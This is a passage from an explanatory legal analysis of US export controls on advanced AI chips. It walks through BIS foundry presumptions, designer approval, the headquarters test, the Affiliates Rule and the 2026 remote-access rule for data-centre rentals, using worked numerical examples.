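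The count depends on knowing how many dies go into the package, so BIS made the place of packaging a condition. According to Mondaq, the foundry can verify the count itself if it does the packaging outside Macau and Country Group D:5. A BIS-approved packager can also do the packaging and confirm the count to the foundry. If a foundry in Taiwan sends finished wafers to an unapproved packager in Shenzhen, neither kind of count is available, however small the die, and the foundry can rely only on the designer's status.

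The presumption shifts the burden of proof from BIS to the foundry, which needs evidence before it ships a chip. Without the presumption, a foundry that shipped a chip based on a false data sheet could argue that it had no way of knowing the sheet was false, and BIS had to show that the foundry had missed a warning sign. BIS put the burden on foundries partly because so few can make such chips, which lets a handful of firms check a much larger number of designers and packagers.

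A low transistor count does not show that a chip is weak. By the H100 arithmetic, an efficient 25-billion-transistor chip could exceed 4,800 TPP and still pass. The ordinary classification rules continue to apply after the presumption is overcome, so a foundry with other reasons to think the chip is controlled can't rely on the count. But a designer willing to lie about performance had a good reason to keep its chips just under 30 billion transistors.

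### Approved and authorised companies

The first list of approved designers had 33 names. Most were large American firms, such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, and some were foreign, including MediaTek and Infineon. The list of approved packagers had 24 names, including TSMC and Samsung, which are also foundries. If the Californian designer in the running example were on the list of approved designers, the Taiwanese foundry could rely on the designer's account of what the accelerator does.

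Other companies can apply. A committee of US agencies looks at an applicant's ownership, its record on export controls, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country are not eligible, because BIS reasoned that they might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Authorised status was meant for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, the groups of close export-control partners, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to give the foundry information for quarterly reports to BIS on the chips sold and their quantities. The foundry fills in a vetting form, on which any unresolved "yes" is a red flag. Its questions include whether the designer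 appears not to be a real business, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anybody seems to be overpaying.

BIS meant to make this status temporary. According to the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, the January 2025 rule let designers hold the status from 13 April 2026 only if they had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 20 additional approved designers.

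### What changed in November 2026

The presumption depended on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, so it lost much of its force when BIS gave up enforcing that rule. A foundry might have to classify a chip as 3A090.a, but the classification alone no longer triggered an enforced licence requirement for a shipment to Rotterdam.

In the remote access rule, BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement and wrote a narrower one based on the chip's designer. According to National Law Review (2026), a new provision in section 744.23 requires a licence "regardless of destination" for an advanced-node chip in 3A090.a if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The requirement applies whoever the buyer is, so the maker needs an American licence to ship such a chip even to a Dutch hospital.

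BIS also no longer accepts either kind of transistor count for a designer that is located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five newly restricted countries, which include Singapore, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Foundries therefore have to check both the designer's own address and its parent's. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats the change as closing one of three routes by which Chinese companies could get computing power: designing a chip themselves and having a foreign foundry make it.

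According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade newspaper, BIS had in mind a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a front company in South-East Asia, keep each chip under the transistor limit and order from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. The report adds that smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor counts. That matters to South Korea, which has six companies on the packager list, because some of the lost orders would have come from honest firms.

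### One chip under both versions

Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a chip for analysing medical images, and a foundry in Taiwan makes it on a 7-nanometre process with about 90 million transistors per square millimetre. The die is 300 square millimetres, so it has about 27 billion transistors. The foundry also packages the chip in Taiwan, with one die and no high-bandwidth memory. The start-up is not on the approved list and can't be authorised, because Singapore is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5.

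Under the 2025 version, the foundry presumes that the chip is in 3A090.a. It then multiplies the die's area by its transistor density and gets 27 billion transistors, which is low enough to overcome the presumption. Unless it has other grounds for suspicion, it can treat the chip as an ordinary one. If the package held two such dies, the count would be 54 billion and the presumption would stand.

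Under the 2026 version, the count no longer matters because the designer is in Singapore. The presumption stands even with one die, and because the start-up has neither status, the foundry needs a licence to send the same chip anywhere. The table shows how the result varies with the designer, assuming the foundry makes and packages this 27-billion-transistor chip in Taiwan and none of the designers is on the approved list.

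| Designer | January 2025 version | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore start-up | Transistor count overcomes the presumption | Licence for any destination |
| Munich firm with a parent in Shanghai | Transistor count overcomes the presumption | Licence for any destination |
| Independent Munich firm that agrees to the reports | Authorised, so its own statement is enough | The same, but after 2026 only for 180 days from its application |
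| Independent Munich firm that refuses the reports | Transistor count overcomes the presumption | Transistor count overcomes the presumption |

For the first two designers, the presumption is now effectively a rule about who the designer is, because the foundry can no longer overcome it with evidence about the chip, however good. BIS had a reason for this, since the count was an imperfect test that a dishonest designer could plan around. But an honest designer in Singapore now has to wait for a committee in Washington to approve it, or for BIS to license its foundry.

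Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot be authorised, because Israel is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, and expects immediate disruption for those without approval. They were also ineligible in 2025, but this mattered less because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. Designers in Germany or Taiwan have until the end of 2026 to apply, followed by 180 days of cover, but Israeli designers have neither.

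It is less clear whether Israeli designers also lose the option of clearing a chip by its transistor count. Israel is in D:4, one of the groups that National Law Review lists, but it is also in A:6, whose members, like Cyprus, were exempt from the October 2023 requirement. BIS describes the affected designers as those in places that "face a license requirement" for advanced chips, and Morrison Foerster says that BIS restored its earlier requirements for the D groups. If BIS also restored the A:6 exemption, an Israeli designer could still clear a small chip by its transistor count, and the disruption would mainly affect larger chips.

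Packaging abroad has also become harder for designers without approved or authorised status. A Taiwanese foundry now needs a licence to send 3A090.a wafers to a packager in Penang, because it is shipping controlled chips to Malaysia. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing still authorises some shipments for development, production or storage, but since January 2025 BIS has limited its use for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorised designers.

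The new version also works only as well as the foundry's information about ownership. A foundry could have measured a die's area itself, but it cannot tell who owns a customer by examining the chip. A front company in Munich that hides its Chinese owner looks to the foundry like the independent firm in the table. It can sign the reporting agreement and claim authorised status, or decline and rely on the transistor count. The foundry's vetting form may expose it, and the quarterly reports give BIS a second chance to notice.

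## When does the buyer's headquarters matter more than the delivery address?

A foundry or distributor that knows its chip falls under 3A090 still has to find out whether a particular sale needs a licence. The delivery address is enough to determine this for some buyers, but for others it depends on the headquarters of a parent company that may be on another continent and may not appear in the shipping documents.

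### The list of about 40 countries

The October 2023 rule covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries on the resulting list just before the changes of November 2026.

BIS's original list included Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan because BIS reused country groups it had created for other purposes. Washington did not view any of the three the way it viewed China. Even where BIS presumed approval, exporters had to apply for a license and wait.

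A list like this is easy to apply because the exporter only needs to know where the goods are going, but it also produces odd results. In late 2023, a French company needed a licence to have chips delivered to its office in Riyadh, while a Saudi company could have the same chips delivered to Paris without one.

### The worldwide licence that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced the list with a licence requirement for every country, with exceptions for certain buyers. Companies in 18 partner economies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could receive chips for use there under the Artificial Intelligence Authorization licence exception. For China and the rest of Country Group D:5, BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

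Most countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Malaysia, fell between these two groups. BIS capped each of these countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without it counting toward its country's cap.

Large data-centre operators could apply for a status called Data Center Validated End User, whose terms depended on where the operator had its headquarters. A cloud company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries could build in many countries with a single approval if it kept most of its AI computing power in the United States and partner countries and put no more than about 7% in any one country outside them. A company headquartered in Malaysia, which was not a partner, needed a separate approval for each country.

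On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster recalls that industry and US partners and allies had protested the rule's impact.

But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. In early 2026, section 742.6 still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to apply. BIS applied the older requirements instead, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains, so in practice exporters went back to the list of about 40 countries.

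### Five countries by name

In November 2026, the remote access rule removed the worldwide requirement from the text and restored the D-group list. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are not in the D groups. Under BIS's rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

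The exception for recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent covers, in Morrison Foerster's words, "ultimate consignees or end users" if the shipper files reports. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and the end user is the party that uses them.

In the running example, the supplier now needs a licence to send the server to the Malaysian data-centre operator, but not to send an identical one to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia. If the subsidiary later sells its server to the Malaysian operator, it needs a licence for that sale, because the sale is an in-country transfer and the requirement covers transfers "within" Malaysia.

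BIS reviews the applications case by case, with no presumption either way. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, BIS considers how effective the destination's export-control regime is and how well the destination's government works with it on enforcement. A Malaysian operator with excellent records could therefore be denied because of its government's record on export controls, which it can do little to change. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a less favorable country group.

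The exception for American companies is partly based on risk, because BIS can penalise a US parent far more easily than a Malaysian one. But it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local competitors. Having a US parent does not prevent a data centre from renting its chips to Chinese customers, which BIS deals with separately.

### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as a further destination with a new licence requirement under the November rule, but BIS's own summary names only the five countries. The discrepancy probably comes from a separate July 2026 rule and the practice of reusing existing country groups for chip controls.

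Until July the UAE was in D:4, so chips going there needed a licence. BIS then moved it out of the D groups and into A:5 to recognise its military partnership with the United States. The chip list covers D countries but not A:5 countries, so the move alone would have ended the licence requirement for the UAE. To prevent that, BIS wrote a separate requirement for the UAE, with an exemption for approved organisations. Holland & Knight is most likely describing this requirement as it appears in the rewritten section 742.6.

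The approved organisations are UAE government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI), and two Emirati firms, G42 and Core42. According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, the two Emirati approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are approved.

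An American headquarters therefore matters less in the UAE than in Malaysia. A small cloud company from Texas can equip its Malaysian data centre without a licence if its supplier files the reports. To do the same in the UAE, it would first need to get onto the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal written answer about a particular case. When their approvals run out, G42 and Core42 must either take the same route or become "U.S. companies", so BIS is treating a company's nationality as something its owners can change.

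### Two routes for one H200

The chip's destination and the buyer's headquarters determine whether a sale needs a licence. Under a rule BIS issued in January 2026, the chip's route can determine whether BIS is likely to grant that licence.

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily. It has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, and its faster memory has a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of roughly 20,900.

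For these chips, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a company sends an H200 to Shanghai from Taiwan, Singapore or anywhere else abroad, BIS still presumes denial, even though the chip's performance and legal classification are the same.

Taiwanese foundries make these processors, so a supplier that wants the favourable review has to bring the finished chips to the United States first. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check there that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, provided it selects the sample itself, and it must have no financial interest in any party to the sale.

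The chips would presumably face a 25% import tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The tariff took effect on 15 January 2026, the same day as the licensing rule, and would come to $7,500 on a chip with a customs value of $30,000. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the chips are taxed as imports.

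| Journey of an H200 | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| From Taiwan to a US laboratory, then to a user in Shanghai | Case by case, if the exporter certifies the conditions |
| From Taiwan straight to Shanghai | Presumed denial |
| From a warehouse in Singapore to Shanghai | Presumed denial |
| From the United States to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur | Presumed denial |
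| From the first licensed user in Shanghai to another user in Shenzhen | Presumed denial |

In the fourth row, a Shanghai company has a better chance of getting H200s at home than at its subsidiary in Malaysia, even though China is where BIS most wants to limit computing power. BIS did not give a reason in those terms, but one condition suggests one. Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau together may not exceed half the number that the supplier has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Chips for Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere would not count towards this limit.

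The limit also excludes any chip designed only for the Chinese market, because it is set at half of the chip's American sales and such a chip has none. BIS separately requires that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the agency published the rule.

The exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from chips for the United States. It must also show how the Chinese customer will keep unauthorised users off the machines, and list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, even if those users are elsewhere. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year because it thought companies were more likely to apply if they might succeed.

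A buyer headquartered in Shanghai falls under two review policies, one for users located in China and one for companies headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS specified that the policy for users in China prevails when both apply. Otherwise, the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies would have overridden the new policy in most cases.

### The headquarters test

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign destination if they are for "an entity that is headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country. BIS published this headquarters test in the Federal Register in October 2023 to stop purchases through subsidiaries abroad, and it took effect on 17 November.

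It is hard to determine how many chips Chinese companies had bought through subsidiaries by then. Those sales needed no licence, so BIS had no applications to count, and the suppliers recorded them as sales to Singapore or Ireland.

The headquarters test applies to the buyer's ultimate parent as well as the buyer. A supplier still needs a licence to sell to a Rotterdam company with Dutch directors, employees and customers if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai. BIS also reads the word "for" in the rule broadly, so some purchases and rentals on a company's behalf count as being for that company. This matters most for remote access.

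The headquarters test applies only to destinations outside the United States. A company headquartered in Shanghai can buy chips through a Texas subsidiary for use in Texas, because a sale inside the United States is not an export.

The table shows how the two tests combine for a chip in 3A090.a. It covers only the requirements that BIS enforced and omits those that depend on how the buyer will use the chip or who designed it.

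| Buyer | October 2022 rules | From 17 November 2023 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospital in Rotterdam | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Shanghai company's subsidiary in Rotterdam | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian-owned operator in Kuala Lumpur | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| American company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur | No licence | No licence | No licence, with reports |
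| Shanghai company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| American company's subsidiary in Shanghai | Licence | Licence | Licence |

A buyer headquartered in a restricted country can need a licence even when the delivery address alone would not require one. A US headquarters can remove a licence requirement only where BIS has written an exception. For example, American ownership helps a buyer in Malaysia but does not remove the licence requirement for China.

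### What counts as a headquarters?

The wording sets no ownership percentage and gives no criteria for deciding where a company has its headquarters. Most cases are easy to decide, but the hard ones tend to involve the groups with the most reason to choose their corporate structure carefully.

Many large Chinese internet companies have a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands and list its shares in New York or Hong Kong, while their executives work in Beijing or Hangzhou. A headquarters test based on place of registration would miss much of the industry it was meant to cover. "Headquartered" more naturally refers to where people run the company, so an exporter would be unwise to rely on the Cayman address.

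A start-up is harder to classify if it moves its chief executive and bank accounts to Singapore while most of its engineers stay in Shanghai. It might have moved to attract foreign investors, to get chips, or both. Its headquarters, in the ordinary sense of the word, are now in Singapore if the executives really make the decisions there. BIS could argue that the move is only on paper, and the outcome would depend on facts such as where the board meets and who approves spending.

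The meaning of "ultimate parent company" can also be unclear. Suppose a Shanghai firm and a Malaysian firm each own half of a data-centre company in Johor. A lawyer could argue that it has two parents or none. If the Shanghai firm owns only 40% but appoints most of the directors, it looks like a parent under a control test but not under an ownership test. If an individual in Shanghai owns the whole company, it has no parent company under the literal wording, but BIS might argue that its headquarters are in Shanghai because the owner runs it from there.

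A note in the remote access rule requires exporters to find out whether a data centre's customers are under the direct or indirect "ownership or control" of people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. Holland & Knight takes this as an expansive reading of "ultimate parent" that includes control. But the note belongs to the new data-centre provision and sets out what exporters must investigate, so it does not establish that every company with a controlling shareholder in Shanghai meets the older test. A cautious seller will still treat control as enough, because wrongly assuming that it isn't would lead to a violation. The seller can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion if the customer is willing to wait for one.

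Checking where a buyer is headquartered is reasonable because a parent company can tell its subsidiary what to do with its chips. But it also burdens subsidiaries that are honest about why they want the chips, such as a Chinese retailer's European arm that wants servers for its European customers. Sellers must also trace ownership through registers that may be incomplete or closed to the public.

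### A test that moved, and a year of doubt

The headquarters test originally stood in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on particular users and uses. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, to section 742.6, where BIS keeps requirements that depend on the item and its destination. The move made sense at the time because, with a licence required for every country, a separate rule for Chinese subsidiaries abroad would have added little.

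When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to stronger chips such as the H100. The only text that required a licence to send an H100 to a Shanghai company's Dutch subsidiary was a paragraph from that rule. The test for weaker chips was still in section 744.23. On one reading, therefore, BIS had stopped controlling such sales of stronger chips while still controlling those of weaker ones.

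That result was absurd enough to count against the reading. The requirement was also older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and when BIS wrote the H200 policy in January 2026, it said it was maintaining the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. BIS would have had no applications to deny if those companies needed no licence. Still, people may stop reading a rule once an agency says it will not enforce it, and a company's lawyer could reasonably have wanted a clearer statement.

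BIS guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, at every destination outside the United States. The promise not to enforce covered only the destination-based requirement for transactions that did not involve such companies. Until further notice, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already had.

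The guidance treated the licence requirement as never having lapsed. An exporter that had supplied a Chinese subsidiary without a licence in the previous year could not argue that its obligation began with the guidance. It could voluntarily disclose the sale to BIS, which normally reduces any penalty.

The section number also matters because the de minimis calculation leaves out the licence requirements in part 744. For example, the $100,000 server with two American-made accelerators worth $30,000 might be going to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Rotterdam. If the headquarters test is in section 744.23, the accelerators don't count, and the controlled US share is 0%. If the test is in section 742.6, they arguably count in full, and the share is 30%, which is above the 25% threshold. Moving the test didn't change which buyers it covered, but it may have changed which foreign-made servers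 it applied to.

According to Holland & Knight, the test is again in section 744.23 after the rescission. That would return this server's share to 0% under the ordinary calculation, although the foreign direct product rule or the remote access rule's see-through provision may still cover it.

### The 50% rule for listed companies

Exporters often confuse the headquarters test with a second BIS rule about corporate ownership, which concerns the Entity List. A listing has traditionally applied to the named company but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed firm could set up a new company under a new name and keep buying.

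On 30 September 2025 BIS published what exporters call the Affiliates Rule. According to the Federal Register notice of that November, a company owned 50% or more by listed entities is subject to the same restrictions as they are. The rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a Malaysian distributor and another owns 25%, the rule covers the distributor because their combined stake is 55%, even though neither owns a majority.

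The rule also applies through chains of ownership. Suppose listed company A owns 50% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C. The rule covers B because of A's stake, and it covers C because B is itself restricted, even though A's economic interest in C is only 25%. If A held 49% of B, neither B nor C would be covered, even if B owned all of C.

The Affiliates Rule is more exact than the headquarters test because it uses an ownership percentage, which a seller can check. It applies only if the parent is on a list, so it does not cover the subsidiaries of an unlisted Shanghai retailer, which the headquarters test does cover. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule also covers owners on BIS's list of military end users and some people and firms under Treasury sanctions. When the rule applies, the subsidiary faces the restrictions in its parent's listing, which may extend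 to every item subject to the EAR, including office printers. The headquarters test, by contrast, concerns advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 9 November, continues the suspension until 10 January 2027 without giving a substantive reason. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the date to the trade truce, under which Beijing in return suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

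Crowell & Moring also advises that exporters must still look into ownership under Red Flag 29, one of BIS's warning signs, during the suspension. That is doubtful, because BIS introduced Red Flag 29 with the Affiliates Rule and has suspended the rule's amendments to part 732, where it keeps the red flags. An exporter that knows of a listed owner would still be careless to ignore it, since the subsidiary may be buying for its parent, and a sale to the parent needs a licence whether or not the 50% rule is in force.

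The suspension does not affect the headquarters test. Until 10 January, a supplier can sell office printers without a licence to the unlisted Munich subsidiary of a listed Shanghai company, as long as the printers are not for the parent or another restricted use. If the subsidiary orders H200s, the supplier needs a licence and should expect a refusal. If BIS lets the suspension expire, the printers may need a licence too.

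## Does renting a chip in another country count as exporting it?

A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Munich is unlikely to get a licence to buy H200s, but it may not need to own any. It can open an account with a data-centre operator in Osaka, upload its data, run several hundred of the operator's chips for three months and download the trained model. The chips never leave Japan. Until November 2026, many lawyers thought such a rental needed no American licence, and they could cite BIS in support.

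### The cloud-computing opinions

The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

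On this view, the operator in Osaka exports nothing to its tenant. BIS took the same approach to software on an American server. A foreign customer could use the software over the internet without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

A sceptic could object that renting out a machine gives it a new end user, and that changing the end user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. The opinions make sense only if the operator remains the user of its own machines and the customer is buying a service. That description is natural for a company that rents ten chips for an afternoon, but strained for one that reserves a whole building for three years and runs its own software on every machine.

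Many readers also interpreted the opinions too broadly. The opinions cover only the operator's service to its customer. The earlier shipment of the chips to Osaka is an export or reexport on any view, and BIS can require a licence for it based on how the chips will be used there. BIS could therefore control rentals without withdrawing the opinions.

For years, renting a chip in another country to an ordinary commercial customer did not clearly count as exporting it. During that time, according to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Import figures can't show how many of those chips were rented to Chinese customers, sent on to China, or neither.

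### The policy statement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence user. The warning also applied to providers that already had the chips and began using them for such training, and to Americans who supported the training.

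BIS based the statement on existing "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for almost any item when the exporter knows of certain dangerous uses. These controls did not cover a provider that trained a shopping assistant for a retailer in Hangzhou. In practice, they also did not cover many providers that trained general-purpose models, because a supplier rarely knows how its customer's customers will use a model that has not been trained yet.

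In other guidance that month, BIS directed exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. That is enough power for more than 7,000 H100s, at roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of its server. The threshold BIS chose in November 2026 is about a tenth of that.

### What section 744.24 requires

The new section applies to exports, reexports and transfers of advanced chips, computers containing them, and related software and technology. Anyone making one needs a licence if they know the items are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power "to or for" companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. No licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

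The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, including close allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. WilmerHale points out that it has no exception for operators headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence if its supplier files reports, but it still needs a licence to rent more than the permitted number to Chinese customers. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips there. Under this section, the Munich subsidiary could rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without anybody needing a licence.

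The words "to or for" extend the control to customers who never open an account. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the preamble that the control covers access for a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a D:5 company or takes part in that training. If a consultancy in Singapore rents 800 H100s in Osaka and trains a model for an insurer in Shanghai, the computing power is "for" the insurer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary, such as a cloud reseller, also counts.

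At 15,832 TPP per chip, 757 H100s stay just under the threshold and 758 exceed it. For newer hardware, National Law Review puts the threshold at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five racks of 72 such chips each. Even below the threshold, a tenant running 757 H100s at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of common outside estimates for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

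TPP is a rate, so the threshold doesn't depend on how much computing a customer does in total. A tenant with 700 H100s for a year stays below it despite using 255,500 chip-days, while a tenant with 800 H100s for a single day exceeds it with only 800 chip-days. BIS's wording includes no minimum period. It also refers to "access", so a contract that lets a customer use up to 800 chips may count as access to 800 even if the customer usually runs 300.

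The threshold applies to all the restricted companies at one data centre combined. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would put an operator over it, although none of them could train much with 80 chips. A single Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without putting any of them over the threshold.

BIS dealt with part of this gap by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network connections let them pool their machines, share work and keep copies of each other's data, so that they run as one. A purely digital link is enough. The definition covers an operator who splits one customer between two neighbouring buildings. It may also cover ordinary cloud companies, since much of what they sell is moving work between sites and keeping copies of data in several places. Morrison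 Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves D:5 customers from the rest. The definition does not make clear what happens if the tenant connects two operators' sites with its own software. Each operator might then be part of a linked data center without knowing it, and so lack the knowledge that the licence requirement depends on.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. In a note to the new section, BIS also expects a supplier to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and to be able to produce it. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

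An operator in Frankfurt with no Chinese customers can therefore lose its supply of chips because its contracts forbid it to name its tenants. The presumption is harsh on such an operator, but without it, operators could comply most easily by buying from suppliers that don't ask who their tenants are. BIS says the required check on customers' owners is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

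A licence may also become necessary long after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, and Morrison Foerster notes that the duty to get a licence falls on whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Suppose the operator in Osaka bought its machines in 2027 for Japanese customers, and a Shanghai company then acquires one of those customers, which rents 800 H100s. If the operator learns of the takeover and continues the service, it could be making a transfer without a licence. BIS requires suppliers who ship without a licence to tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need one.

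Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule came out posed a different problem, because their case involves no transfer or change of use. BIS gives them 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. On that wording, a pending application is not enough. Those that miss the date "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale remarks that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat makes more sense as commercial pressure, since an operator that ignores it may be unable to buy the next generation of chips.

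The one notable exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. BIS exempts them because it considers them less of a threat to national security. A Hangzhou retailer could rent 2,000 H100s in Osaka to run such a system if the exporter files a report. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest, and the definition excludes anything that generates new content. The retailer would no longer qualify if it also used the chips overnight to train a model that writes product descriptions. An operator can tell that its chips are busy much more easily than it can tell which of the two jobs they are doing.

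### 600 chips, then 800

Suppose a Japanese operator in Osaka has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to the Munich subsidiary. Japan is not one of the five newly restricted countries, so the address causes no difficulty. The tenant's access is:

600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200 aggregate TPP

This is 79% of the threshold, so section 744.24 requires no licence, assuming the operator has no other tenants with a parent in a D:5 country.

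The operator then offers the same tenant 200 H100s at a second site in Nagoya, which also has 1,000. If the sites are separate, the Nagoya access is 3,166,400 and neither site is over the line. If the operator runs them as one pool, the total is:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 aggregate TPP

The operator now needs a licence before it gives the tenant access to a 758th chip, even though it moves no hardware. The licence requirement also extends beyond the tenant's 800 chips, because it applies to items going to a data centre that provides access above the threshold. A supplier that sends 100 more H100s to Osaka for a Japanese university therefore appears to need a licence for those too.

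BIS says that a second, older control also applies to remote tenants. It reads the 2023 headquarters test to mean that the chips are for any company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that a supplier who knows about this use needs a licence whatever the total. The first arrangement in Osaka comfortably passes the new control but fails this one, because the tenant uses 60% of the site's computing power.

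| Chinese-owned tenant's H100s | Aggregate TPP | Share of the site | Section 744.24 | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.95 million | 60% | Below the threshold | Covered |
| 600 of 1,000 | 9.50 million | 60% | Below the threshold | Covered |
| 600 of 1,000 in Osaka and 200 of 1,000 in linked Nagoya | 12.67 million | 60% and 20% | Covered | Osaka covered |
| 800 of 10,000 | 12.67 million | 8% | Covered | Not covered |

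The 50% test has no minimum size, so it covers even the 60 chips in the first row, which would fit in eight servers. A large cloud company will rarely meet it, because a single customer rarely takes more than half of a very large site. An operator can also easily avoid meeting the test by growing. If the Osaka operator installs 200 more chips for other customers, the tenant will have 600 of 1,200 chips, which is exactly 50%, and the test will no longer be met.

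An operator would be unwise to count Osaka and Nagoya together to bring the share down to 40%, because BIS wrote the concept of linked data centres for section 744.24 and the older control has no such concept.

BIS may also treat applications under the two controls differently. It reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but presumes denial for most sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. If that presumption applies to applications under the older control, the tenant in the first row, with 60 chips, is less likely to get a license than the tenant in the last row, with 800.

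### What "for an entity" meant in 2023

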